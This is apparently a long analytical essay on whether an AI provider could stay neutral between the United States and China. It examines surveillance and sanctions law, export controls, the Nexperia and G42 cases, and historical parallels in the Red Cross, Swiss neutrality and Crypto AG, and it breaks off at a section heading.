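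Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad and requires American providers to help. A special court approves the general procedures each year, but not the individual targets, who numbered more than 260,000 in 2023. In 2024 Congress extended the duty to many more businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, reportedly after a data-centre company successfully challenged an order. Congress renews the section for only a few years at a time, but if it lapses, surveillance that the court has already approved can continue for a while.

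The FBI can also use a national security letter to demand records about a customer without a judge's approval. It can obtain a name and billing records this way, but not the content of messages.

Keeping its servers in Singapore would not exempt an American provider from US government demands for data. Microsoft once won a case over emails stored in Ireland, but the CLOUD Act of 2018 then required American providers to produce data they control wherever they keep it. Investigators still need a warrant or another valid legal demand. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American government without France's consent. He said he could not, but that it had never happened.

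Carniaux could answer in general terms, but a provider usually cannot discuss a particular demand. Section 702 orders are secret, the FBI can attach a gag order to a national security letter, and a court can forbid a provider to tell a customer about a warrant. The provider can challenge these restrictions, but it must keep quiet in the meantime. If it publishes totals for national security demands, it must use broad ranges that start at zero, so a company that reports between 0 and 499 letters may have received none or several hundred.

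Some companies have tried to get around this with a "warrant canary", a regular statement that they have received no secret demands, which they remove if one arrives. Reddit's was missing from the transparency report it published in 2016, and its chief executive said he had been advised not to comment. Readers could infer that Reddit had probably received a demand, but not what the government wanted or whose data was involved. A canary is also of little use to a provider with millions of customers, because a demand about any one of them would mean removing the statement for all of them.

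A gag order can therefore prevent an honest provider from proving that it is neutral. If the only secret order it had received concerned a terrorism suspect, it could not tell Beijing that the order had nothing to do with Chinese shipping. Beijing could not check the provider's records either, since showing them would break the gag. Beijing would have reason to assume the worst, because SWIFT shared its records with the US Treasury for more than four years before a newspaper found out.

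## Would a provider based in another country be freer?

The Chinese government would distrust an American provider mainly because of what the US government can order it to do, sometimes in secret. A provider based in another country would avoid some of those orders. China is the only other country whose companies offer advanced AI on a comparable scale. The European Union forbids its companies to obey certain American sanctions, and smaller states such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates want to host computing for customers from any country.

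### What Chinese law requires

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work, and to keep what they learn about it secret. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies ask for this help. If a European shipyard kept its designs on Alibaba's cloud, Chinese intelligence could ask Alibaba for them, and Alibaba could not warn the shipyard.

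The Chinese government reads the law more narrowly. It points to Article 8, which requires the agencies to act lawfully and respect people's rights, and in 2023 its foreign ministry said that it does not ask companies to break local law by handing over data held abroad. The telecoms company Huawei gave American regulators a Chinese law firm's opinion that no Chinese law could force the company to put back doors in its equipment. The legal scholar Donald Clarke answered in 2019 that the law's wording hardly matters, because a Chinese company that wanted to refuse the security services would have no independent court to protect it.

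As written, this duty resembles the American one, since section 702 also compels help and keeps it secret. But American companies can oppose their government more openly. Anthropic publicly called an American order wrong, sued the Pentagon and won in one of two courts. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba and the payments company Ant, criticised China's financial regulators in October 2020, and within two weeks the authorities halted Ant's huge share sale.

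Article 36 of China's 2021 Data Security Law also bars anyone from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without the Chinese authorities' approval. The American CLOUD Act, however, requires American providers to produce data they control, wherever it is stored. An American provider with data in China could therefore break one country's law by obeying the other's. Amazon and Microsoft avoid much of this problem by letting Chinese partners operate their cloud regions in China, separately from the rest of their networks. This arrangement is workable, but customers who use those regions are relying on a Chinese operator.

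Another law of 2021, the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, applies to refusals of service. Article 12 forbids any organisation or individual to carry out or help carry out a foreign state's "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens and organisations. Those who suffer a loss can sue in a Chinese court. Beijing presents the law as a defence against sanctions that have no basis in international law. Foreign business groups complain that it leaves their members to choose which country's law to break. A cloud company required by American sanctions to close a Chinese customer's account could face that choice.

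China can also stop its own companies from serving foreigners. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (Martina, 2026, Reuters) reports that Beijing is considering restrictions on overseas access to some leading Chinese models. A Brazilian bank that switched to a Chinese provider after Anthropic's shutdown in June might lose that service in the same way.

### Europe's ban on obeying American sanctions

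The EU's blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, dates from 1996, when Europe objected to American sanctions that punished foreign companies for trading with Cuba, Iran and Libya. Article 5 forbids European companies from complying, "actively or by deliberate omission", with the American laws listed in an annex. Article 6 lets a company that suffers a loss because of those laws recover damages from whoever caused it. The EU added the renewed American sanctions on Iran to that annex in August 2018.

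SWIFT still suspended some Iranian banks three months later, and most large companies left Iran. The French oil company Total gave up a gas project there, explaining that American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing. The American penalties were also much larger. Germany's maximum fine for breaking the blocking statute is €500,000, whereas the French bank BNP Paribas had agreed in 2014 to pay the United States almost $9 billion for violating its sanctions. A company could apply to the European Commission for permission to comply with the American rules, or leave Iran and give a commercial reason.

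In November 2018, days after new American sanctions took effect, Telekom Deutschland ended the telephone and internet contracts of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank with a branch in Hamburg. Telekom's parent group earned about half of its revenue in the United States. In December 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the bank could rely on the blocking statute even though no American official had ordered Telekom to act. If the evidence suggested that Telekom was obeying the sanctions, the company would have to prove that it had ended the contracts for another reason. But the judges also told the German court to consider whether continuing the contracts would expose Telekom to disproportionate losses.

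So a European provider that depends heavily on the American market might be allowed to stop serving the customer. The statute's annex also does not cover the American controls on advanced chips, so a compute operator in Frankfurt that refused Chinese customers because of those controls would not breach the statute.

### Nexperia between two courts

A European company may also have to deal with its own government and a great power at the same time. The chipmaker Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, has been in this position since the autumn of 2025. It makes simple chips for cars and phones and has nothing to do with training AI models, but like a global compute operator, it has essential sites on both sides of a political divide. Its factories in Germany and Britain make silicon wafers, and its plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut, package and test them.

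The Chinese electronics company Wingtech bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020. In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. According to DutchNews.nl's *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025), American officials told the Dutch government in June 2025 that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controlled Wingtech, would almost certainly have to leave. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions to Nexperia and all other companies at least 50% owned by anyone on the list.

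The Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, intervened the next day. He used the Goods Availability Act to give himself the power to block decisions that would move production or knowledge out of the company. He told parliament in a letter (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025) that Zhang had been shifting money, technology and equipment to a foreign company of his own, and that Europe would soon have lost its wafer production. Separately, some of Nexperia's directors went to court in Amsterdam. The judges suspended Zhang and placed all but one of Wingtech's shares in the company under an administrator.

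The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure (DutchNews.nl, 2026), but the timing makes it hard to believe that the new American rule was irrelevant. Van Gerven (2025), in *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia*, points out that Zhang had resisted changes that would have let the company qualify as Dutch and escape the restrictions. The government's denial can be true even if the rule mattered, because the threat of sanctions may have caused the behaviour that worried the minister. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's summary, *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, refers to signs that Zhang changed the company's strategy "under the threat of upcoming sanctions". The judges said that the minister's order played no role in their decision.

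On 4 October China prohibited Nexperia's Chinese plants and their subcontractors from exporting certain products. Car makers ran short of chips, and some production lines stopped. China relaxed the ban after President Trump met President Xi Jinping at the end of the month, and the United States agreed to suspend its ownership rule for a year. The two great powers had settled the most urgent part of a dispute about a Dutch company while the Dutch government was still verifying the terms from their announcements. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November.

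The court measures stayed in force, and the dispute moved to a second court. In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and its managers in Dongguan, where Nexperia's main Chinese plant is, seeking 8 billion yuan (over $1 billion) and to regain control of the company. China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026) describes the accusation as carrying out or assisting "discriminatory restrictive measures" from the Dutch side, the wording of Article 12. In August the Dongguan court froze 2.14 billion yuan of assets, and on 2 November it issued another order that Wingtech could use to stop Nexperia from selling assets or intellectual property.

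On 11 November, the Amsterdam court barred Wingtech from using the Dongguan order in that way and gave it seven days to withdraw two of its claims in China. One demanded an end to the Dutch investigation, and the other demanded all of Nexperia's shares free of charge if the investigation continued. The penalties for disobedience are up to €300 million in total, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China. Nexperia is suing Wingtech in Amsterdam for $2 billion.

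While the dispute was in court, Nexperia lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries in the last quarter of 2025 and recorded one-off losses of $1.18 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). About 70% of its shipments had come from the Dongguan plant. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026) reports that the Chinese business began looking for other sources of wafers and that the plant was working again by September 2026. The Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

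Nexperia's managers in Nijmegen and Dongguan could each obey the court that had power over them, but nobody could run one company that obeyed both. A compute operator with data centres in Europe and China might split faster, because its data centres can work without each other, whereas Nexperia's plants needed one another's products. Each half would keep serving its local customers. A model provider would have more trouble, since the half without the developers would soon be offering an outdated model.

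### How American law follows a chip

A provider in a third country might avoid having any sites in China or the United States, but it would still need chips. American export controls ordinarily apply to goods leaving the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends them to items made abroad if they are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the factory that made them relies on equipment that is itself such a product. The rule then requires a licence for particular destinations, buyers or uses.

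In 2020 the United States applied the rule to Huawei. TSMC, which made Huawei-designed chips in Taiwan using American tools, stopped supplying the company that September. In October 2022 the United States used the same method to keep advanced AI chips from China, wherever the chips were made. Almost every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment, so a provider in Singapore or Brazil has no supplier of leading chips that the rule doesn't cover.

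Buying Chinese chips doesn't necessarily free a provider from American control. In May 2025 BIS warned that anyone using certain Huawei AI chips, in any country, risked violating American export controls, because the chips had probably been designed or made with American technology without a licence. Enforcing the controls inside China would be very difficult, but a company in a third country with American suppliers or customers would have more to fear.

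Until recently, an operator that had obtained its chips lawfully could rent them to Chinese customers over the network, because BIS did not regard remote use as an export. BIS closed much of that gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule controls what buyers may do with the hardware and leaves the definition of an export unchanged. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now require a licence if they are used in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China.

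The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion to China. Qualifying buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt, although the supplier must report the sale. A Singaporean compute operator therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor could install in Singapore without one. In the Taiwan war example, the Chinese shipping line's freight planning might be too small to count as "significant". But an operator that wanted to offer large Chinese companies the same service as large American ones would need Washington's consent.

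China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Article 12 already provides one. If the Singaporean operator drops a Chinese customer to comply with the rule, that customer could try to sue it in China. How much this mattered to the operator would depend on whether it had business or property there.

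### G42 chooses American chips

The Emirati AI company G42 tried to work with both China and the United States. It used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies while working with American firms such as Microsoft and OpenAI. American officials worried that advanced technology would leak to China through G42. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company could not work with both sides and would phase out its Chinese hardware. Its investment arm then sold its Chinese holdings.

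Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and Brad Smith joined G42's board. Both companies gave security assurances to the American and Emirati governments. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's leading processors. G42 had given up its Chinese partners because it valued the chips more. No UAE law had required any of this, and American law did not forbid G42 from owning Huawei equipment in 2023.

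G42 made a sensible commercial decision, since China could not have supplied comparable processors in those numbers. But it can no longer present itself to Beijing as equally distant from both powers. Tehran also seems not to consider G42 neutral, since the Revolutionary Guards included it among the companies they threatened in March 2026.

### Pressure on governments to pick a side

American control over supply worries some of Washington's closest partners. At the G7 summit in June 2026, days after the order against Anthropic, French President Emmanuel Macron warned the other leaders and the heads of AI companies about an America that "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". TechCrunch's *World leaders want American AI* reports that he said this would hurt the providers as well as their European customers. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi shared the concern.

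The leaders discussed a scheme to guarantee "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. Countries and companies could qualify if they used the models to strengthen their defences against rivals such as China. The scheme would make a cut-off less likely for France or India, but it wouldn't help a provider that wanted to stay neutral, because joining would require taking a side.

The United States has been building a larger group on similar lines. In late 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a non-binding agreement on the supply of models, chips and critical minerals, which about two dozen countries had joined by August 2026. In July 2026 Xi started a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Kazakhstan was the only country known to belong to both.

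The State Department then drafted a letter to 35 countries that had signed a related American statement. Martina, who saw the draft, quotes its warning that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft ruled out membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", though it did not mention China. An American official told Reuters that "you can't have it both ways". Reuters could not establish when the department would send the letter or whether it would change the text first, so the draft is better evidence of what officials wanted than of settled policy.

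Governments have tried to keep some independence. The EU and several European states signed Pax Silica in June, but a European official insisted that the EU's legislation was "not up for negotiation", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The political scientist Ian Bremmer doubts that forcing countries to choose is wise, asking in GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026) why they would bet on policies that may not outlast President Trump.

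Middle powers such as Japan, India and Canada have a weak bargaining position, however. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) argues that they can balance between the United States and China as long as both mainly want to sell AI. If the great powers came to treat AI chiefly as a military resource, they would share the best systems only with countries they trusted, and the others would have to find a patron. A war over Taiwan would presumably cause that shift. The government of a country that had joined Pax Silica might then impose the American restrictions on its own providers.

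### Does moving the headquarters help?

RISC-V International moved from the United States to Switzerland because members in several countries were nervous about American trade restrictions, and a neutral AI provider would move for the same reason. The organization maintains RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions a processor can carry out, which began at the University of California, Berkeley. Its foundation was a Delaware corporation before the move, which it completed in March 2020. Its chief executive, Calista Redmond, told Reuters in 2019 that no restriction had yet affected the group. Large Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, have been prominent members.

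RISC-V's move from Delaware reassured the members it was meant to reassure, but it did not put the project beyond American reach. In 2023 members of Congress from both parties asked the government to restrict Americans' work on RISC-V that might help China, and the Commerce Department said the next year that it was reviewing the risks. The standard's best protection was probably that it was public, because American export law largely exempts published information. It would have had that protection in Delaware too. A provider selling access to a secret model or scarce chips would lack that protection.

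The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, has contributors around the world and no corporate owner. But the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that employs its leading developers, is American. In October 2024 one of those developers, Greg Kroah-Hartman, removed about a dozen Russians from the list of maintainers, the people who review changes to particular parts of the code, citing "various compliance requirements". Another developer later said the restriction applied to people whose employers were under American sanctions.

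Linus Torvalds, the Finnish-born creator of Linux, supported the removals and refused to reverse them. The Russians lost their part in running the project but could still download, use and alter the kernel. Moving the foundation to Geneva might not have saved their positions, because American sanctions also apply to American citizens abroad, and many of the people and companies behind the kernel are American.

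Suppose an American model provider moved its headquarters to Singapore anyway. If it left nothing in the United States, the government could no longer use the Defense Production Act or section 702 against it. American intelligence could still try to break into its systems, and would not need the special court's approval to do so abroad. These are real gains, but most of the provider's other dependencies would move with it:

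| What the provider depends on | What changes after the move | Where this has already mattered |
|---|---|---|
| New and replacement chips | Little; American licences may still be necessary | TSMC and Huawei |
| Rented data centres | Nothing, if the operator is American | Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google |
| American employees | Little; sanctions follow them abroad | Linux |
| Dollars and American customers | Nothing | SWIFT, Total and Telekom Deutschland |
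| The home state | A different government can give orders | Nexperia |

The provider might not even be able to take its best product with it. Export law most clearly covers transfers like sending a model's weights from California to Singapore, so the Commerce Department could require a licence and refuse to grant it. A government would be most likely to refuse in a crisis, when the provider would have the strongest reason to leave. The provider would have to move years earlier, or start abroad and train its models there.

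The providers least exposed to Washington are Chinese companies that run Chinese models on Chinese chips, but Beijing can give them orders. A provider in a third country can depend less on one great power by buying from the other, as G42 did when it replaced its Huawei equipment. To be free of both, it would need advanced chips that neither could cut off, and no company sells such chips yet.

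## How did the Red Cross and Switzerland make their neutrality believable?

A company that moves to Switzerland hopes to benefit from the country's reputation for neutrality, which took two centuries to build. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a private organisation in Geneva, has an even stronger one, because opposing armies let its staff cross the front and talk to their prisoners. When Microsoft called for a "digital Switzerland" in 2017, it offered both as models for the technology industry.

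### How the ICRC works

Five citizens of Geneva founded the ICRC in 1863 to help wounded soldiers, and at first they did not intend to send anyone to a battlefield. According to the ICRC, the national Red Cross societies of countries at war asked it to send people, because those societies were seen as too close to their own governments. The demand for a neutral organisation therefore came from within the warring countries, whereas no army has asked for the neutrality that an AI provider announces.

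The Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has joined, allow the ICRC to visit prisoners of war, speak to them without witnesses and run a central agency that tells families where they are. *Tools to do the job* (Debuf, 2016) explains that states gave the ICRC this mandate but do not govern it. Its governing body has 15 to 25 members, who choose their own successors and may not hold high public office in Switzerland or work for an organisation that favours one side in a war.

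All the ICRC's members are Swiss. Debuf writes that this is generally seen as a safeguard, and it means that no citizen of a belligerent has a vote as long as Switzerland stays out of the war. By 2015 the ICRC had legal privileges and immunities in 103 countries. The Swiss government has also signed an agreement that guarantees the ICRC's "independence and freedom of action". An AI provider's home state has made no such promise and can change in a single evening what the company may do, as Anthropic found in June 2026.

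The most unusual of these immunities protects the ICRC from having to give evidence in court. In February 1999 prosecutors at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a former ICRC employee could testify about what he had learned in his job, and the judges refused. According to the tribunal's *Trial Chamber III Rules that ICRC need not testify before the Tribunal* (1999), they held that customary international law gives the ICRC an "absolute right" to keep such information out of court, so they did not have to weigh its confidentiality against the interests of justice. The rules of the International Criminal Court now protect the ICRC too.

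This matters because a prison commander would not let in a delegate he expected to testify against him. An American AI provider is in almost the opposite legal position, because a court can order it to hand over a customer's data and forbid it to tell the customer.

The ICRC uses this protection to talk privately with every side. A delegate who learns that guards are beating prisoners reports it to the detaining authorities, not to the press. In 2003 and early 2004, the ICRC repeatedly told American officials about abuse in Iraqi prisons, including Abu Ghraib. The public learned of the abuse from photographs in April 2004, and read the ICRC's findings only because someone leaked its report.

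A red cross on a white background, the Swiss flag with its colours reversed, marks medical staff, vehicles and buildings that nobody may attack. An army that uses this emblem as a disguise to kill enemies commits a war crime. Armies also have a reason not to misuse it, since their own ambulances carry it.

### A service that both armies wanted

These legal protections would have achieved little if belligerents had not wanted the ICRC's help. Its largest task in the Second World War was to serve prisoners of war. *The ICRC and the detainees in Nazi concentration camps (1942–1945)* (Farré, 2012) compares the ICRC to an international postman. The American Red Cross sent more than 200,000 tonnes of goods, worth about $168 million, to Allied prisoners. Ships paid for by Washington or London carried parcels to Lisbon under the ICRC's flag. The parcels then went to warehouses in Switzerland and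 on to the German camps in sealed railway wagons.

Germany let the trains in partly because the Allies held German prisoners, so each side could retaliate if its own soldiers were mistreated. The ICRC had the same rules for both sides, but most of its work helped Allied soldiers because Germany held most of the prisoners. The ICRC did much worse where the two sides had no such bargain. The Soviet Union had not joined the 1929 convention on prisoners of war, and Germany refused to apply it to Soviet soldiers. About three million of them died in captivity.

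The ICRC cannot force anyone to let it visit prisoners. In October 2022 Zelensky accused it of doing too little to reach Ukrainians held by Russia. It replied that it had been asking for access for months and could not visit them without Russia's consent.

Armies also have less to fear from a neutral organization whose task is narrow. A food parcel keeps a prisoner alive but does not help either side win a battle, at least not soon. Computing power is not confined to a narrow task, because the same chips can run a hospital's records system and an army's targeting model.

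### The silence of October 1942

The ICRC's silence about the Holocaust shows the drawback of this method. Germany had refused to discuss deported Jews with it since December 1939. On 29 April 1942 the German Red Cross said it would give no information about "non-Aryan" detainees and asked the ICRC to stop enquiring. In 2002 Bugnion, then an ICRC director, said in *Dialogue with the past* that he had no doubt senior ICRC officials knew of the genocide by the summer of 1942.

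The ICRC drafted a public appeal that raised four concerns: the bombing of civilians, the tightening of the blockade, the deportation and massacre of civilians, and the treatment of prisoners of war whom the 1929 convention did not protect. It named neither Jews nor Germany. The appeal would have criticised both sides, since the blockade was mainly an Allied weapon and the Allies were expanding their bombing, but it achieved this balance by listing a naval blockade alongside genocide.

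Even this draft had wide support at first. According to the Arolsen Archives' *The powerlessness of the ICRC during the Nazi period*, the historian Jean-Claude Favez found that 21 of the 23 Committee members favoured a public appeal. But when they met on 14 October 1942, they decided not to issue it. Philipp Etter, who sat on both the Committee and the Swiss cabinet, spoke against it. The cabinet did not want the appeal.

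Bugnion gives several reasons for the decision. Members feared for the work with prisoners of war, and some did not want to embarrass the Swiss authorities. Even those who most wanted an appeal thought it would change nothing.

The first fear had some basis. Earlier that month, Germany and Britain had begun shackling each other's prisoners in a quarrel over the raid on Dieppe, and the rules that protected millions of men looked fragile. But Germany also had soldiers in Allied camps, so expelling the ICRC would have hurt Germany too. The ICRC's silence did almost nothing to help the Jews, because Germany was already refusing every request about them.

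Historians disagree about what the ICRC's failure was. Favez concluded that it should have spoken out and taken the "supreme risk" of using all its moral authority. Bugnion thinks the timidity of its private diplomacy was the more serious failure. The ICRC never sent its president to Berlin or wrote to Hitler or Himmler, and its leaders made no high-level approaches on behalf of the victims until the summer of 1944. Farré complains that the debate over the ICRC's silence has drawn attention away from what its relief work in the camps achieved.

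The ICRC helped some persecuted civilians, but on a small scale. By May 1945 it had sent over 122,000 parcels to concentration camps, though they did not reach the prisoners in the worst conditions. Its delegate in Budapest, Friedrich Born, set up about 60 homes that sheltered 7,000 to 8,000 Jewish children. The ICRC calls its efforts for persecuted civilians a failure apart from Born's work and a few other cases.

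The ICRC's leaders took decades to speak plainly about its silence during the Holocaust. Its president publicly expressed regret in 1995, and two years later its director of archives called the silence "the heart of the moral failure" (JTA, *Red Cross official apologizes for group's stance in Holocaust*, 1997). Maurer went furthest in *Remembering the Shoah* (2015), saying as ICRC president that the organization had treated Nazi Germany as a "regular partner" that sometimes broke the law, and that the organization had "lost its moral compass".

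The ICRC has since changed its rules. It still raises violations privately first, but it may withdraw from a country or publicly denounce a belligerent. It issues a denunciation only if the violations are serious and repeated, its delegates have seen them or can reliably establish them, private approaches have failed to stop them, and speaking out is in the victims' interest. Belligerents know these conditions beforehand, so a denunciation need not look like taking sides.

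Providers face the same choice in a milder form. Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit under a rule against mass surveillance that it had already published, which made the decision easier to defend than if it had written the rule for the occasion. But the ICRC can speak out and stay neutral because it supplies nothing to either army. A cloud company that disconnects one army changes the balance between them, even if it has good reasons.

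### Stolen data and a digital emblem

In January 2022 the ICRC discovered that intruders had broken into its servers. They had accessed personal data on more than 515,000 people, including detainees, missing persons and their families, according to the ICRC's *Sophisticated cyber-attack targets Red Cross Red Crescent data on 500,000 people* (2022). At least 60 national societies had collected the records. The ICRC had to shut down the systems it normally used to reunite about twelve missing people a day with their families.

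The ICRC first reported an attack on the Swiss company that hosted its data, then corrected this and said the intruders had targeted its own servers. It did not know who was responsible. It later found that they had entered about ten weeks before the breach was detected, through a flaw it had not patched. Its right to withhold information in court did not protect the data from theft. A provider with honest owners and a friendly government could fail to protect its customers' data in the same way.

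The ICRC had by then begun work on a digital emblem, which would show hackers that a computer belongs to a hospital or relief organisation. It developed a design called ADEM (Authentic Digital Emblem) with the Swiss university ETH Zurich and showed a prototype on 9 July 2026. A protected server would carry a cryptographic signature that forgers could not easily copy and that visitors could use to check who had vouched for the server.

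The design closely follows the painted cross. D'Cunha and Vignati, two advisers at the ICRC, write that no central body would approve each use, just as nobody in Geneva approves each ambulance. An attacker would also have to be able to read the emblem without revealing himself, as soldiers can when they look at a red cross through binoculars. A military hacker would be unlikely to check for an emblem if doing so gave him away.

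The emblem will not stop a determined attacker. Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* reports that testing will take several more years, that nobody yet knows the cost, and that some organisations may be unable to afford it. Critics wonder whether belligerents who bomb hospitals will spare hospital servers. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC answers that people had similar doubts in 1864, when some feared that marked ambulances would attract fire, but the opposite happened. That precedent is encouraging, though hackers are harder to identify and shame than soldiers who shell an ambulance.

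States would also have to write the emblem into law, either by amending an annex to Additional Protocol I or by negotiating a new protocol. Amending the annex would be quicker, but the United States, Israel and Iran never joined Additional Protocol I. A new protocol would bind only the states that accepted it.

A commercial data centre could not use the emblem for itself, because the law reserves it for medical services and certain humanitarian work. A hospital that rented servers there might mark them. This would help against a hacker, who can pick out one machine among thousands, but would do little against a drone striking the building.

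### What the ICRC tells technology companies

The ICRC mainly warns technology companies about losing protection, and has not invited them to become neutral in the way it is. Carbonnier, the ICRC's vice-president, observes in *From Hackers to Tech Companies* (2025) that companies selling cloud storage or cybersecurity to an army in peacetime may not realise what those contracts could mean for their staff and buildings once a war begins. The ICRC has been discussing these risks with companies for some years.

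In an earlier advisory, the ICRC told companies to monitor how customers use their services in wartime, according to The Record's *Red Cross says tech companies should protect civilians during conflicts*. The advice is sensible but hard to follow for a provider that has promised not to read its customers' data.

The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) puts more of the burden on governments. The ICRC asks them to separate military from civilian infrastructure, physically or technically, as far as they can. For the ICRC's goal of keeping civilians alive, a company's loyalties matter less than whether it hosts military systems separately from civilian ones.

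### Why Europe accepted a neutral Switzerland

Switzerland's neutrality also began with other states' interests. After Napoleon's defeat, Austria, Britain, France, Prussia, Russia and Portugal recognised it as permanent in a declaration of 20 November 1815, which stated that Swiss neutrality and independence from foreign influence served the true interests of all Europe. France and Austria had fought over the Alpine passes, and each preferred a neutral Switzerland to one that the other controlled. Even in peacetime, a permanently neutral country cannot join an alliance that would oblige it to fight.

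Neutrality needed more than a written guarantee to be believable. The great powers had guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839, but Germany invaded it in 1914 because the German army's planned route to Paris crossed Belgium. Switzerland could defend its neutrality with an army and mountainous terrain. In September 1939 it mobilised about 430,000 soldiers from a population of just over four million. Its commanders later prepared to retreat into the Alps and blow up the Gotthard and Simplon railway tunnels, which carried German coal to Italy. German officers drew up invasion plans in 1940, but Hitler never ordered an attack.

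Switzerland made itself useful as well. It has often represented countries in states with which they had broken off relations, including the United States in Iran from 1980. The Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative* lists such "good offices" among the benefits of neutrality, along with security, independence and prosperity. A provider can also make itself useful to several states, but it has no territory to defend and cannot make an attack harder as an army in the mountains can.

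### Gold and arms in the Second World War

Switzerland's usefulness to Germany later embarrassed the country. In 1996 its parliament set up an independent commission, led by the historian Jean-François Bergier, to examine Switzerland's conduct during the Nazi period. The commission could inspect the archives of private companies, including banks, and published its final report in 2002.

Its best-known findings concern gold. Germany needed foreign currency to buy tungsten from Portugal and other materials abroad, but sellers were increasingly unwilling to accept gold directly from the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank. The Swiss National Bank bought about 1.2 billion francs' worth of gold from the Reichsbank during the war and paid in francs, which sellers would accept. Much of the gold that Germany sold had come from the central banks of Belgium and the Netherlands, which Germany had occupied.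 The Swiss National Bank's directors knew by 1941 that Germany had looted gold, and they kept buying.

The Swiss National Bank's directors argued that a neutral central bank should deal with both sides, and the bank did buy even more gold from the United States and Britain than from Germany. This impartiality failed morally because Germany, unlike the Allies, was selling gold that belonged to other people. In 1946 Switzerland paid the Allies 250 million francs to settle their claims over the gold, without admitting any legal obligation.

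Switzerland came closer to taking a side through its trade. After France fell in June 1940, the Axis surrounded Switzerland and could stop its imports of coal and food. Most of Switzerland's arms exports between 1940 and 1944 went to Axis countries. The Swiss government also advanced more than a billion francs in credit, which let Germany buy Swiss goods, including weapons, and pay later. The 1907 rules did not restrict private arms sales but barred neutral states from helping with them, and the Bergier Commission concluded that state credit for buying weapons breached neutrality.

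It is hard to say how much these favours protected Switzerland. In 1943 Germany's economics minister, Walther Funk, said Germany could not do without its gold dealings in Switzerland for even two months, which suggests that they gave Germany a reason not to invade. Swiss veterans credited the army. Both probably mattered, as did Germany's more urgent need for its divisions elsewhere.

The Swiss case shows how unequal pressure can undermine neutrality. Germany could cut Switzerland off and the Allies could not, at least until 1944, so the Swiss policy of dealing with everyone shifted in favour of Germany, the nearer and more dangerous customer. An American provider would face similar pressure from Washington in a war with China, and would have less room to resist because, unlike Switzerland, it does not make its own laws.

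### The cipher company that belonged to the CIA

Foreign governments trusted Swiss companies partly because Switzerland was neutral, and American and West German intelligence agencies exploited that trust for decades. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold machines that governments used to encrypt their diplomatic and military messages. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's BND secretly bought the company for about $5.75 million and hid their ownership behind a foundation in Liechtenstein. They had the machines built so that their codebreakers could read the messages.

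More than 120 countries bought equipment from Crypto AG, including Iran, Argentina, India and Pakistan. During the Falklands War in 1982, American codebreakers reportedly read Argentine messages and passed information to Britain. Iran became suspicious, and in 1992 it arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, who knew nothing of the secret. It held him for nine months, until the company paid $1 million for his release.

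The BND sold its share to the CIA in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. The public learned the full story in February 2020, when The Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF reported on the two agencies' secret histories, in which the CIA called the operation "the intelligence coup of the century".

A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found later that year that Switzerland's intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company. The service had hidden this from most of the government and had itself benefited from the weak machines. Although Switzerland had not started the operation, the inquiry held the country partly responsible.

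Crypto AG's customers had the same evidence that foreign customers of a neutral AI provider would have. They could check the company's address and listen to its salesmen, who were often sincere, but they could not easily find a weakness hidden in the design of its encryption machines. Customers of a Swiss AI provider would find it just as hard to detect a weakness in a model that ran on the provider's computers, and even harder to find out who could read their questions.

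The Soviet Union and China suspected ties to the West, so they never bought the cipher machines. Neutral branding worked on middling and poor countries that could not build good machines of their own, but not on the great powers, which would be the hardest to convince in a war between them.

### Sanctions on Russia and the vote of 2026

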